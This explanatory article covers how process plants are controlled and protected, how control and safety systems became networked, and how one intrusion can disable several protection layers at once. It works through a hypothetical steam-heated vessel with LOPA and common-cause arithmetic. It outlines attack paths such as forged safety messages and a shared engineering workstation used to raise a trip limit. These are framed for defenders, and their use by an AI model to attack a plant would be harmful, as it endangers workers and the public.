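# Learned controllers in critical infrastructure and combined safety and security failures

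## How an industrial plant is controlled and protected

Computers run most refineries, chemical works, power stations and water treatment plants. The computers, networks and devices that monitor and move physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from office information technology (IT). OT includes both a control system and a safety instrumented system (SIS). The control system keeps the process at its targets during normal operation. The standards call it the basic process control system, and in large plants it is usually a distributed control system (DCS). The SIS uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

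When control and protection are separate, a serious accident requires both to fail at the same time. Two developments have made this easier to imagine. Plants have connected their control and safety systems to each other and to business networks, so one intruder may be able to reach both. Engineers have also begun to use machine learning to produce control rules instead of writing them, and these learned controllers can fail or be tampered with in ways that older controllers could not.

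### The control loop

The basic unit of a plant is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes its three parts. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a breaker, carries out the command. The process responds and the cycle repeats, every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others.

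A hypothetical vessel of liquid with a steam heater serves as an example. Its layout is ordinary, and its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It runs at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. A sensor sends the pressure to a controller, which sets how far a valve in the steam line opens. If the pressure rises, the controller closes the valve a little, so less heat goes in and the pressure falls back. At full heating, with the steam valve fully open, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute.

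In most loops of this sort the rule inside the controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula. Write *e* for the error, the set point minus the reading. The change in valve opening is then

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·(de/dt)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the constants P, I and D. Suppose P is 20 percentage points of valve opening per bar. A reading of 10.4 bar gives an error of −0.4 bar, and the first term closes the valve by 8 points. Anyone with the three constants and the recent readings can work out what the controller will do next.

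A learned controller turns measurements into commands using a rule that was learned from data or in simulation rather than written by an engineer. In *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) call this rule a policy, which maps the state of the plant, such as a temperature and a concentration, to control inputs, such as a coolant flow. The policy trained for a chemical reactor in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes in two temperatures and outputs a valve opening between 0 and 1.

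Loops can also be stacked, so that the output of one is the set point of another. In a DCS, a supervisory controller sends set points to many controllers in the field. A learned controller can therefore be placed at more than one level. On the vessel, it might move the steam valve itself, or it might only choose the pressure set point for a PID controller that moves the valve. Bloor and colleagues report research on both arrangements, and on a third in which the learned part adjusts the PID constants.

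### The layers around the loop

Control loops fail in ordinary ways, such as when a valve jams, a sensor freezes or a cable works loose. Engineers therefore surround the loop with protection layers, which are safeguards that can each stop an accident even if all the others fail.

The first is usually an alarm that an operator must respond to. Because the alarm protects the plant only if someone acts on it, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts the whole chain: the sensor, the annunciator that sounds or flashes, the operator's response, and the equipment the operator then moves. In *Control systems*, a technical document for sites with major hazards, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It also warns of alarm floods, in which a disturbance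 sets off more alarms than anyone can act on. Most alarms do not count as safety equipment. They let operators correct small upsets early, so that the automatic protection is needed less often.

HSE separates normal operating limits, within which the control system works, from the wider safe operating limits, which protection has to defend. A safety instrumented system (SIS) is part of this protection and contains one or more safety functions, each with a sensor, a logic solver and a final element such as a valve. Its logic is deliberately simple. It acts if a measurement such as pressure reaches a set limit, and it does not hold a target or optimise anything. The automatic shutdown action is called a trip, and it should normally stay in force until a person resets it. An interlock is a related device that blocks a dangerous command, such as opening the steam valve on an empty vessel, and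 releases automatically once the condition has passed.

A trip that cuts off steam is passive, because nothing further has to work once the valve has shut. A trip that starts emergency cooling is active, because it needs pumps, power and water for as long as the danger lasts. HSE counts all of these as part of the protective system.

Behind the electronics stand mechanical devices. In a common type of relief valve, a spring holds a disc shut, and when the pressure on the disc overcomes the spring, the valve opens and lets fluid out. The last layer is containment, meaning the vessel wall itself and, outside it, a bund, a low wall or basin that catches spilled liquid. Neither prevents the upset. A relief valve trades a burst vessel for a release of its contents, which may be hot, flammable or toxic, so plants pipe the outlet to somewhere safer. On the example vessel the layers look like this:

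| Layer | Set point | What it measures with | What decides | What moves | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | 10 bar | Control pressure sensor | Controller | Steam control valve | Yes |
| Alarm and operator | 12 bar | Alarm pressure sensor | A person | Steam control valve or a hand valve | Usually, in the alarm logic and screens |
| Safety instrumented system | 14 bar | Its own pressure sensor | Logic solver | Separate shut-off valve in the steam line | Usually; relay logic has none |
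| Relief valve | 16 bar | The disc, under pressure from the fluid | A spring | The disc | No |
| Containment | None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The software column, if anything, understates the software in the upper layers. HSE points out that "smart" sensors and actuators can also contain logic, so a plant with a relay-based trip may still have code in the sensor that feeds it. The relief valve and the steel contain no code. NIST lists relief valves, analogue gauges and hand-operated valves among the non-digital mechanisms that can limit the damage from a cyber incident, but adds that some of them need a person to travel to the equipment, and that people are slower than automatic controls.

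### One fault, minute by minute

Suppose the steam control valve jams fully open while the vessel is at 10 bar. The sensor correctly reports the rising pressure, and the controller correctly commands the valve to close further with each cycle, but the valve does not move.

After four minutes the pressure reaches 12 bar and the alarm sounds. The operator sees that the valve has been commanded to close but the pressure is still climbing, concludes that the valve has stuck, and sends a colleague to shut the hand valve upstream. The trip is due four minutes after the alarm. According to *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a page by the consultancy The Petro Solutions, companies typically require at least 10 to 15 minutes for a response from the control room, and a job out in the plant can need considerably more. By that standard the vessel's alarm would earn no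 credit as a protection layer against this fault. It might earn credit against a slower fault, such as a valve stuck only partly open with the pressure rising at 0.2 bar a minute, which would leave ten minutes between alarm and trip.

At eight minutes the pressure reaches 14 bar. The safety instrumented system detects this with its own sensor. Its logic solver cuts power to the shut-off valve, and a spring closes it. This design is fail-safe because a power cut or a severed cable would also have closed the valve. The heating stops and the pressure levels off. The plant loses some production and has to repair a valve.

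If the shut-off valve has also jammed, the pressure reaches 16 bar at twelve minutes and the relief valve opens. Engineers size this valve to release as much as full heating can generate, so the pressure stops rising even though the steam is still on. The outcome depends on the strength of the vessel only if the relief valve is also blocked. If the vessel then fails, the outcome depends on the bund.

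Engineers allocate these minutes in advance. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining journal PTQ, gives process safety time as the time to the trip plus the time available for the safety function to respond. With 16 bar as the end point, the vessel has 12 minutes, with 8 before the trip and 4 after it. The sensor, logic and shut-off valve must complete their response within those 4 minutes. Raising the trip to 15 bar would prevent some unnecessary shutdowns but leave only 2 minutes for the response.

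A frozen sensor is a worse fault than a jammed valve. If the control sensor sticks at 9.5 bar, the controller calculates a constant error of +0.5 bar, the integral term of the PID formula keeps growing, and the steam valve opens fully. If the alarm uses the same sensor, it never sounds, and the operator's screen shows a steady 9.5 bar while the real pressure climbs. The safety instrumented system still protects the vessel because it has its own sensor. HSE asks designers to look for other shared parts as well as sensors. Where protection and control share a power supply, a room, a cable route or a maintenance crew, the designers must define how the two remain independent.

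### The levels of the plant network

Protection layers describe what stands between a fault and an accident. A second scheme describes which computers can talk to which. Researchers at Purdue University created it in the early 1990s, as the training institute SANS recounts in SANS's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, to set out good practice for the relation between industrial control systems and business networks. Srinivasan and Karimi (2025), in *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, go through the levels from the bottom:

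- Level 0 is the physical process and its field devices: on the vessel, the pressure sensors and the steam valves.
- Level 1 holds the controllers, including the safety controllers.
- Level 2 holds the control room's screens and local records, for supervision of one part of the plant.
- Level 3 serves the whole site. It includes the plant historian, which is the long-term store of measurements, and the engineering workstations, the computers from which engineers change the programs of controllers.
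- Level 4 is the site's business network, with production scheduling and similar systems.
- Level 5 is the corporate network, with email and internet access.

A buffer network between Levels 3 and 4, called the demilitarised zone (DMZ), lets the two sides exchange data without connecting directly. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a business computer at Level 4 cannot directly contact anything at Level 2 or below. An intruder who enters through an office email must then cross several boundaries to reach a valve.

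Versions of the model differ in detail. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), put distributed control systems (DCSs) at Level 2, while Srinivasan and Karimi put them at Level 1. The difference matters little, since a DCS has both field controllers and a supervisory part. According to CISA, predictive machine learning models typically run somewhere in Levels 0 to 3, and large language models in the business levels above. A learned controller that moved the vessel's steam valve would belong at Level 1, and one that only chose set points could be a level or two higher.

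The model sorts equipment by function and distance from the process, so the controller that heats the vessel and the logic solver that stops the heating are both on Level 1. The levels alone put no boundary between them, which leaves a gap in protection. NIST observes that defences between zones do not restrict an intruder's movement within a zone, so operators who want to separate safety controllers from ordinary ones have to do so as an additional step.

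### Functional safety and cybersecurity

The engineering of trips and interlocks is part of a discipline called functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standards, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs, in a presentation (IEC, 2022). The *IEC61508 Guide* gives the example of a heat sensor in the windings of an electric motor that cuts the power before the motor overheats. Thicker steel would also make the example vessel safer, but that is not functional safety, because steel does not respond to inputs.

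Functional safety deals with two kinds of fault. Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out or break, and engineers can estimate their rates from experience with many similar parts. Systematic faults are mistakes in a specification or design that cause a failure whenever particular conditions arise. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that all software faults are systematic because software does not wear out, so engineers cannot use component failure statistics to calculate a program's reliability. They rely instead on disciplined specification, design and testing, and sometimes on a second system built with different technology.

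*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese technical vocabulary, distinguishes safety from security because the word *anquan* can mean either. It assigns hazards, malfunctions, human error and foreseeable misuse to safety, and adversaries who have a goal and adapt to cybersecurity. CISA defines security by the properties it preserves in information and information systems, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. For hazardous sites, *Cyber security*, from the UK regulator HSE, describes cyber security as the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on protecting its control systems.

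A design that works against random failure may not work against an attack. A jammed steam valve does not cause the shut-off valve to jam, but a person who has forced the steam valve open has every reason to attack the shut-off valve next. Spare components are a sound answer to random failure, but NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. Fail-safe design has the same limit. The vessel's shut-off valve closes when it loses its holding signal, so an attacker who can send that signal can keep the valve open.

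Safety and security also conflict in daily work. Security staff want to install software patches quickly, but NIST says that in a plant both the vendor and the user need to test an update thoroughly first, the owner must schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may need validating again afterwards. Locking a screen after three wrong passwords, which is sensible in an office, is dangerous in a control room when the plant's pressure is at 13 bar. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

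Separate committees wrote the safety and security standards for industrial plants. *How Secure Are Your Process Safety Systems?*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, traces this to 2002, when the International Society of Automation gave industrial cybersecurity to a new committee instead of asking its existing committees to add security to published standards. The security series, ISA/IEC 62443, therefore developed apart from the process safety standards, IEC 61508 and 61511, although working groups liaised between them. In a plant that keeps this division, the safety engineers can assume that the steam valve and the shut-off valve will not fail together, while the security team lists both as reachable from one engineering workstation, and nobody has the job of comparing the two documents.

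## How digitalisation connected control and safety systems

Older safety systems were either mechanical or self-contained units with no connection to the rest of the plant. According to the certification company DNV GL, the systems that replaced them on oil and gas installations are mostly digital, and many are integrated with process control, which gives an intruder something to attack. Plants made this change in stages, each for a sensible reason.

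### From relays to shared networks

On the example vessel, a relay-based trip would work through wiring alone. At 14 bar, a pressure switch opens and cuts the current to a relay, which removes the holding signal from the shut-off valve. To change the limit, someone must go to the switch and adjust it by hand. In a programmable safety system, the limit is a number in a controller's memory that an engineer can change from a keyboard.

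*The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security* (Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb, 2022) dates the programmable logic controller (PLC) to 1969 and describes the safety controller as a type of PLC with more self-diagnosis, redundant parts that vote on each decision, and a certificate from an independent body. Self-diagnosis was an improvement because a stuck relay gives no warning until someone tests it. Hard-wired systems are still available. *ICT Security and Independence* (Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues, 2021), a study by the research institute SINTEF for Norway's petroleum regulator, mentions some that meet the highest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 and whose logic cannot be changed over a network.

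Companies connected control and safety systems to other networks because people outside the control room wanted the data. *Integrated management of safety and security in Seveso sites* (Ylönen, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2022) describes pressure from business departments for live production figures at plants that hold enough dangerous substances to fall under the EU's Seveso directive on major accidents. It also reports that process safety engineers often supported the same connections, because live data lets someone step in early when a disturbance begins. *Integrated Management of Safety and Security Synergies in Seveso plants* (Heikkilä, Nissilä and colleagues, 2021), guidelines from Finland's VTT research centre and its partners, gives simpler management as the reason for connecting parts of chemical plants to the internet. Fewer people now work on offshore installations, and Onshus and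 colleagues report that operating companies want essentially all information sent ashore for analysis.

An industry group for functional safety sorts the results into four arrangements in The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017):

| Arrangement | Connection between control and safety | Engineering workstation | Logic solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | None | Separate | Separate |
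| Interfaced | One data link, typically a simple serial cable | Separate | Separate |
| Integrated | A common network | Separate or shared | Separate |
| Common | Inside one controller | Usually shared | Shared, in some products with separate processors |

The association called the air gap a legacy concept. Integrated systems were increasingly prevalent by 2017, and common ones were still few.

### What the two systems share

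Offshore safety systems generally use the same network infrastructure as process control, according to *Security and Independence of Process Safety and Control Systems* (2022), a journal article that grew out of the SINTEF study. Sharing a network saves cable and lets operators see control loops and trips on the same screen. Certifying the whole network for safety messages would be slow and expensive, so engineers usually treat it as a "black channel", meaning they trust nothing between sender and receiver and put the checks at the two ends. Each message carries an error-detecting code, the identities of sender and receiver, a sequence number and the time by which the next message is due. If any check fails, the receiver goes to a safe state.

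These checks catch accidental corruption. Onshus and colleagues warn that an unauthorised person can manipulate the messages with little difficulty and without triggering the checks. If the vessel's pressure reading travelled this way, an intruder on the network could send the logic solver a well-formed reading of 10 bar while the real pressure was 15 bar. Some plants put safety traffic on a separate virtual network. Without encryption, this only labels the traffic and does not stop an attacker who already has access to the plant network.

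The engineering workstation is a more direct path, because its purpose is to change programs. If the control and safety systems share a workstation, there is only one set of tools to buy and learn. But engineers change control programs far more often than safety programs, so the computer that can rewrite the safety trip is also regularly used for other work. The 61508 Association notes that a shared workstation would normally have access protection to prevent inadvertent changes to the safety system. This protection may not prevent deliberate changes by an intruder who has taken over an engineer's session, because the intruder may already have the engineer's permissions. A firewall between the control and safety networks is of little use if the workstation has legitimate access to both.

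Plants also share operator stations, clocks and domain controllers (the servers that check passwords and permissions) between control and safety systems. A common clock helps investigators put alarms and trips in the right order after an upset, and one login system is easier to run than two. But an intruder with administrator rights on the domain controller may be able to create accounts on both systems. On a shared operator station, the same intruder could falsify the control and safety readings together, so the operator could not check one against the other.

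The plant historian sends measurements up through the levels of the plant network, but each level passes on only averages or the values that have changed. Companies that want the full record therefore install edge devices, small computers that collect data close to the process and bypass these levels. To avoid losing data, an edge device has to use a two-way protocol, and Onshus and colleagues worry that something else could travel with the messages into a sensor that belongs to a safety function.

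A data diode would close that path. In one design, a light-emitting diode faces a light sensor and there is no return fibre, so data can leave the protected network but not enter it. But the equipment on the protected side eventually needs updates, and sending a technician offshore is expensive. According to the same study, many owners of data diodes also build a second connection for updates, which means data can enter the protected network again.

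Remote access lets engineers work onshore, where an offshore explosion cannot hurt them, and gives the crew quick help from suppliers and specialists. But equipment that once had no link even to the office network becomes reachable over the internet. Under the security standard IEC 62443, suppliers should be able to block remote configuration of the safety system, but the plant's owner decides whether to ask for this. Under Norway's 2021 design standard for automation, NORSOK I-002, the entrance to the facility would have the strictest of four security levels and the area around the safety system would have the lowest. Onshus and colleagues doubt that this gives the best protection, because lower staffing will probably mean letting more people and firms through the entrance.

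A plant that buys its control and safety systems from one vendor has one party to hold responsible when something fails. But the two products may have similar architectures and software from the same team, so one flaw can exist in both. Other suppliers can also end up serving both systems. For example, a private 5G network could carry office, control and safety traffic through one base station, whose settings the telecoms company could change through a cloud service.

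It is hard to establish how far control and safety systems have become connected. The SINTEF researchers found that Norwegian companies generally lacked systematic analyses of dependencies, and concluded that the industry had not adequately documented independence. They relied on documents and seven interviews, mainly with suppliers, so the finding concerns missing evidence and does not show how many safety systems an intruder could reach.

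### The dispute over integration

Supporters of integration say it saves money because a plant needs only one set of spare parts, one training course and one contract. They also claim it improves safety, because people can make mistakes when they specify, program and maintain a data link between two separate systems. Jenkins and Goble (2016), of the safety consultancy exida, argue in a white paper on burner control that a properly designed combined system can reduce engineering, operating and maintenance errors. Their argument concerns simple equipment such as a single burner, and the paper is published by Siemens, which sells such systems. *Integrated but separate*, an article in ABB Review, also published by a manufacturer, describes a safety system that shares a processing unit with the distributed control system and credits it with improvements to the control side. Common controllers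 can also detect a larger proportion of their own faults.

*Security and Independence of Process Safety and Control Systems* makes a more disinterested argument, that separation past a certain point could make a plant less safe. Complete independence requires duplicate equipment. A second sensor or valve needs its own flanges in the pipework, and the process can leak at every flange. Separate networks that still have to exchange data are also more complex than a single network. The risk of leaks is a good reason to hesitate before adding a valve, but it doesn't apply to a separate engineering workstation or password server, which are the items an intruder would want.

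The 61508 Association gives the conventional reasons for separating control and safety systems. Separation keeps faults in the control system from affecting the safety system and lets engineers change the control system freely. It also makes the safety system easier to validate and secure, and reduces the analysis needed to show that the design is sound. The association allows a common controller but says that one may need significant extra measures. It would prefer separate teams to design the control and safety parts, with separate documents and test procedures, which reduces the saving from sharing a controller.

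Donnelly and colleagues go further and advise buyers to avoid every level of integration and, where possible, all software in the safety system. Vendors reply that partitions separate the safety program from the control program inside the same machine, but Donnelly and colleagues answer that partitioned memory is still shared memory. They also doubt the software's quality, citing a 2018 survey of 1,703 embedded-systems designers in which 43% did not use regular peer review of code and 41% did not rerun old tests after a change. That survey covered many kinds of product, from medical devices to cars, so it is weak evidence about certified safety controllers.

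Much of the disagreement depends on what the partition has to withstand. Separate processors and diverse code are a serious defence against a crash or a programming error in the control software, and a certifier can examine them. If the threat is an intruder, how the controllers are arranged matters more than whether they are certified. An integrated system can still give its safety controllers their own security zone behind a firewall. The 61508 Association points out that a common controller puts control and safety in one zone, which leaves no place for a firewall between them.

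### What IEC 61511 requires

Clause 11.2.4 of IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the general standard IEC 61508, covers the separation of control and safety systems. Donnelly and colleagues describe the clause as making separation mandatory, but the wording that Onshus and colleagues quote is milder. If the owner does not intend to qualify the control system to IEC 61511 as well, the safety system must be separate and independent "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". A note allows the two systems to use the same physical equipment if the owner can show that a fault in it would not compromise the safety functions.

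This leaves owners two alternatives to full independence. They can qualify the control system to the safety standard, though few do because it was not built for that. They can also argue that a particular shared item does no harm, and the standard does not define how much independence is sufficient. IEC 61508 is firmer at first, requiring the control system to be independent of the safety system, but it also leaves room for argument by then requiring a "sufficiently low" probability of simultaneous failure.

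Control and safety systems stay separate partly because a combined design takes so much effort to justify. According to *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, an engineering handbook, the analysis needed under the 2004 US edition of IEC 61511 can be extensive and usually ends in complete separation. This may help explain why shared controllers have stayed rare while shared networks have spread, since the logic solver gets more of this analysis than the equipment around it.

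The note about shared equipment also fits attacks badly, because its test is based on what happens if the equipment has a fault. If the vessel's shared engineering workstation breaks down, the logic solver keeps running its program and the trip still works at 14 bar, so the workstation passes the test. But an intruder who controls the same workstation could raise the trip setting to 20 bar. In the US edition of the guidance volume, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2018) warns users that electronic security issues may affect the document and that the committee had not yet addressed them in that version.

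Norway's regulations are stricter in form. The process safety system must work independently of other systems, and may interface with them only if their failures cannot adversely affect it. The rule has its origins in accidents, including the Bravo blowout of 1977 and the Piper Alpha fire of 1988. An industry guideline gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable connections, but the examples date from 2004, before edge devices and cloud services.

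### Two professions with one plant

Shared equipment gives safety engineers and security specialists a common problem, and past attacks suggest it is a practical one. Ylönen and colleagues cite a review of 369 physical and digital security incidents in the process industry. Incident numbers rose significantly after 2000, and about 27% of the incidents in the last 20 years had cyber-related causes, at a nearly constant rate apart from a peak between 2000 and 2004. In that review, *Analysis of events involving the intentional release of hazardous substances* (2021), Iaiani, Casson Moreno and colleagues found that cyber-attacks and improvised explosives were the most common modes of attack at chemical and petrochemical sites. Insiders with permission to enter carried out several of the successful attacks. Part of the rise since 2000 may be due to better reporting, since such reviews can count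 only known incidents.

*Analysis of Cybersecurity-related Incidents in the Process Industry* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2021) reviews 82 cyber incidents from some 50 years, which Ylönen and colleagues also discuss. Most led to stolen data, blocked systems or malfunctions. At least 15 reached the operational technology of petrochemical installations. The incidents with major physical consequences involved hydrocarbon pipelines, but the researchers consider it credible that the same course of events, such as raised pressure with the alarms disabled, could occur in process plants.

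Ylönen and colleagues held 23 interviews in Finland, Italy and the Netherlands to see how plants organise the work. Eleven were with chemical companies and Seveso sites, and most of the rest were with regulators and trade bodies. A separate IT unit usually handled cybersecurity, and in a multinational it might be based at headquarters in another country. Nearly all the companies were multinationals, so the interviews provide little evidence about small firms, which may have no such unit.

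The two groups also review hazards separately. Safety engineers commonly use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team examines each section of the plant and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature departed from its intended value. The study covers random failures and human error, but usually not several failures at once. On the vessel, the team would consider a steam valve stuck open and, separately, a shut-off valve that fails to close. Security assessors often copy the worst consequence from the safety study, although an attack may put the plant in a condition that the study did not cover.

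Security and process safety specialists use similar terms with different meanings, which makes it harder for them to communicate. According to JPT's *Malware Attack Forces Oil and Gas Cybersecurity and Process Safety To Converge*, security specialists often call safety controllers "undocumented devices" because the controllers are separate from the systems those specialists know. The trade magazine credits the Triton malware of 2017, which targeted a plant's safety system, with making the two groups work more closely.

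Safety and security sometimes have conflicting aims. Safety depends on people sharing information about hazards, while security limits who may see it. During a nuclear plant's maintenance outage, safety staff want clear labels on critical components so that nobody touches them by mistake, but those labels would also show a saboteur where to go. The need for revalidation, which slows patching, also hinders encryption. Encrypting a safety function's messages would make them much harder to forge, but Onshus and colleagues explain that it changes certified equipment and so leads to slow and costly recertification. Their solution is to put the whole safety system inside a protected zone. The messages remain vulnerable to forgery, so the plant depends on keeping intruders out of the zone.

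Heikkilä and colleagues propose that plants keep specialists in both safety and security and combine the activities where their work overlaps: risk assessment, incident reporting, emergency management, the management of changes, and information for the public. They expect this to take mostly staff time. Ylönen and colleagues found some of this already in practice, with incident reporting systems that cover both subjects, joint emergency exercises, and IT experts who take part in discussions of process safety. Joint risk assessment was uncommon, and they judged integrated management to be still "in its infancy".

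Their project also produced a joint assessment method called PHAROS, in which process, control and security experts work backwards from an accident. If the accident is a burst vessel, the physical mechanism is overpressure, which requires the steam valve to be open and the shut-off valve to stay open. The team looks for manipulations that would cause both, such as a false set point in the controller and a higher trip limit in the logic solver. The team also notes the safeguards that no manipulation can reach, here the spring-loaded relief valve at 16 bar. Unlike a HAZOP, the method treats the two open valves as one event. No plant had used it by 2022. *Synergies among safety and security in the prevention of major accidents* (Iaiani, 2023) later applied it to an illustrative case study.

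In 2022 no management standard required plants to manage process safety, physical security and cybersecurity together, and neither did the Seveso directive, which covers more than 12,000 establishments. The directive does require operators to identify and reduce major-accident risks, and Ylönen and colleagues argue that this must include cyber risks. Each company could decide how to combine safety and security work, and the researchers expected progress to be slow and uneven.

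## How one compromise cancels the benefit of separate layers

Companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much protection a hazard needs. In this short calculation, each layer cuts the expected frequency of an accident by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. The cuts multiply only if the layers fail independently. In a well-designed plant, random faults in different layers are close to independent. But if one engineering workstation can reprogram both the controller and the trip, an intruder there can disable both layers at once, so their failures are no longer independent.

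### Layer of protection analysis

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) traces LOPA to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, in 1993. The analyst takes one initiating event, such as a control failure, and one accident that could follow from it. The accident happens only if every layer in between fails, so its frequency is

F = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Here f₀ is how many times a year the initiating event occurs. Each PFD, or probability of failure on demand, is the chance that one layer fails when needed.

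Suppose the control system of the example vessel fails and leaves the steam valve open once in ten years, so that f₀ is 0.1. The trip fails once in every 100 demands, and so does the relief valve. Then

F = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

or 1 in 100,000. A company with 1,000 such vessels would expect one to burst every hundred years, on the cautious assumption that the vessel wall never holds once the relief valve has failed.

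Engineers often run the calculation backwards, starting from a target accident frequency to find how much protection a layer must provide. The safety specialist Chambers says they usually find how often the accident would happen with no protection, apply the layers, and compare the result with the target. If the result is too high, the plant needs more protection. With a target of 1 in 100,000 a year, the vessel's trip must make up for what the relief valve doesn't provide, so it needs a PFD of 0.00001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.01.

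The international standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their average PFD. *Towards strategic resilience of process plants and critical infrastructure* (Kosmowski, 2022) lists the ranges, and the last column below applies them to the vessel's trip.

| Level | PFD of the safety function | Burst frequency of the vessel with such a trip |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year |
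| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 a year |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million a year |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million a year |

Each range includes its lower end, so a trip with a PFD of exactly 0.01 has the lowest PFD that still counts as SIL 1. Engineers can also put a safety function inside the control system, but Kosmowski notes that it usually reaches no more than SIL 1 because the control system is complex.

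The IET's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), which the British engineering institution wrote with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the PFD comes purely from hardware reliability. A SIL 3 trip therefore has very reliable components, but its PFD does not account for the chance that someone changes its code.

The multiplication also assumes that one failure makes the next no more likely. Strictly, the second factor in the vessel's calculation should be the chance that the trip fails given that control has failed, and the third should be the chance that the relief valve fails given that both have. LOPA uses the ordinary PFDs instead. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) states that the layers must be independent of each other and of the initiating event. Where analysts cannot ignore a dependence, it recommends fault tree analysis, which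 works through the combinations of failures that lead to an accident and can include a shared cause. Fault trees need special tools and training, so companies have good reason to stay with LOPA as long as its assumption holds.

### Why the alarm earns no credit

The vessel's calculation leaves out the alarm at 12 bar. With HSE's usual assumption that an operator fails one time in ten, the alarm would cut the burst frequency to one in a million per year. But when the steam valve jams fully open, the operator has too little time to respond for that assumption to hold.

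Even with a slower fault, the alarm would earn no credit if it ran in the same control system. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, analysts should not count equipment from a control loop whose failure started the sequence. If the processor that runs the loop freezes, the alarm logic on it freezes too, and the operator's screen may keep showing the last good values. Chambers (2016), in a presentation from HSE's laboratory, adds that the operator may have to act through a valve that belongs to another layer. On the vessel, an operator would first reach for the steam control valve, which may be the part that has jammed.

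This rule is stricter than necessary for accidental faults. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*, a conference abstract, reports from industry experience that a control loop's processor fails at least a hundred times less often than its sensor or valve, so the processor still works in 99 of 100 loop failures. The abstract uses this to argue for relaxing a related rule about adding up the failures of many loops. By the same reasoning, an alarm with its own sensor and enough time to respond would fail in about 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 of cases, or 11%, compared with 10% for a fully separate alarm. This reasoning fails if the initiating event is an intrusion, because an intruder has every reason to target the processor, which controls the valve, the alarm and the display.

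### Common-cause failure

Engineers already had to deal with shared causes of failure inside the safety system. Suppose the vessel has two identical protection channels, each with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve, and either can stop the steam. Each has a PFD of 0.01. If they failed independently, both would fail once in 10,000 demands. But one technician may miscalibrate both sensors, or one frost may block the pipes that lead to them.

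The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that hit the other channel as well. With β at 5%, the calculation has two parts:

- Both channels fail from one cause: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
- Both channels fail separately: (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009

The total is 0.00059, about 6 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the shared causes. A third identical channel with the same β would hardly help, because the contribution from separate failures would almost vanish but the 0.0005 from shared causes would remain.

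Analysts estimate β by scoring a design on eight factors from IEC 61508, which Kosmowski lists. They include physical separation, diversity of equipment, maturity of the design, staff training, and control and testing of the environment. A design with good scores is less likely to lose both channels to frost or a careless technician. None of the eight headings refers to an intruder, and some of the recommended measures can help one. The IET warns that redundant and diverse equipment may improve security but may also give an attacker more places to start.

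Common-cause analysis normally covers failures within one layer. exida's *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattack* applies the idea across layers, because a sophisticated intruder with a single point of entry can compromise control, alarms and trips together. A 5% common-cause share would be far too low for such an event, because an intrusion that reaches both control and safety systems can disable the trip every time.

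### The vessel with a shared compromise

Butcher (2019), in a presentation from HSE, draws a cyber attack as a new cause of accidents beside human error and equipment failure, with a possible direct effect on the control and safety systems. A fault tree for the vessel then has a second branch. An intruder opens the steam valve, raises the trip limit out of reach, and leaves only the relief valve in the way. If this happens f_c times a year, the burst frequency is

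F = (f₀ × PFD of trip × PFD of relief valve) + (f_c × PFD of relief valve)

The trip does not appear in the second term. With the vessel's figures, F = 0.00001 + (f_c × 0.01). The table also shows the effect of replacing the trip with one ten times better.

| Shared compromises a year (f_c) | Bursts per 100,000 years, trip PFD 0.01 | Bursts per 100,000 years, trip PFD 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
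| 0.0001 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 10.1 |

One shared compromise in 1,000 years doubles the risk, and one in 100 years multiplies it by eleven. The better trip would cut the risk tenfold without attacks, but it cuts it only from 2.0 to 1.1 in the third row and makes almost no difference in the last.

The two terms are equal when f_c equals f₀ × the PFD of the trip, which is how often control and trip would fail together by chance. That is once in 1,000 years for the vessel and once in 10,000 years with the better trip. A plant with much better protection against random failure therefore has a lower total risk, but a much rarer attack can double it.

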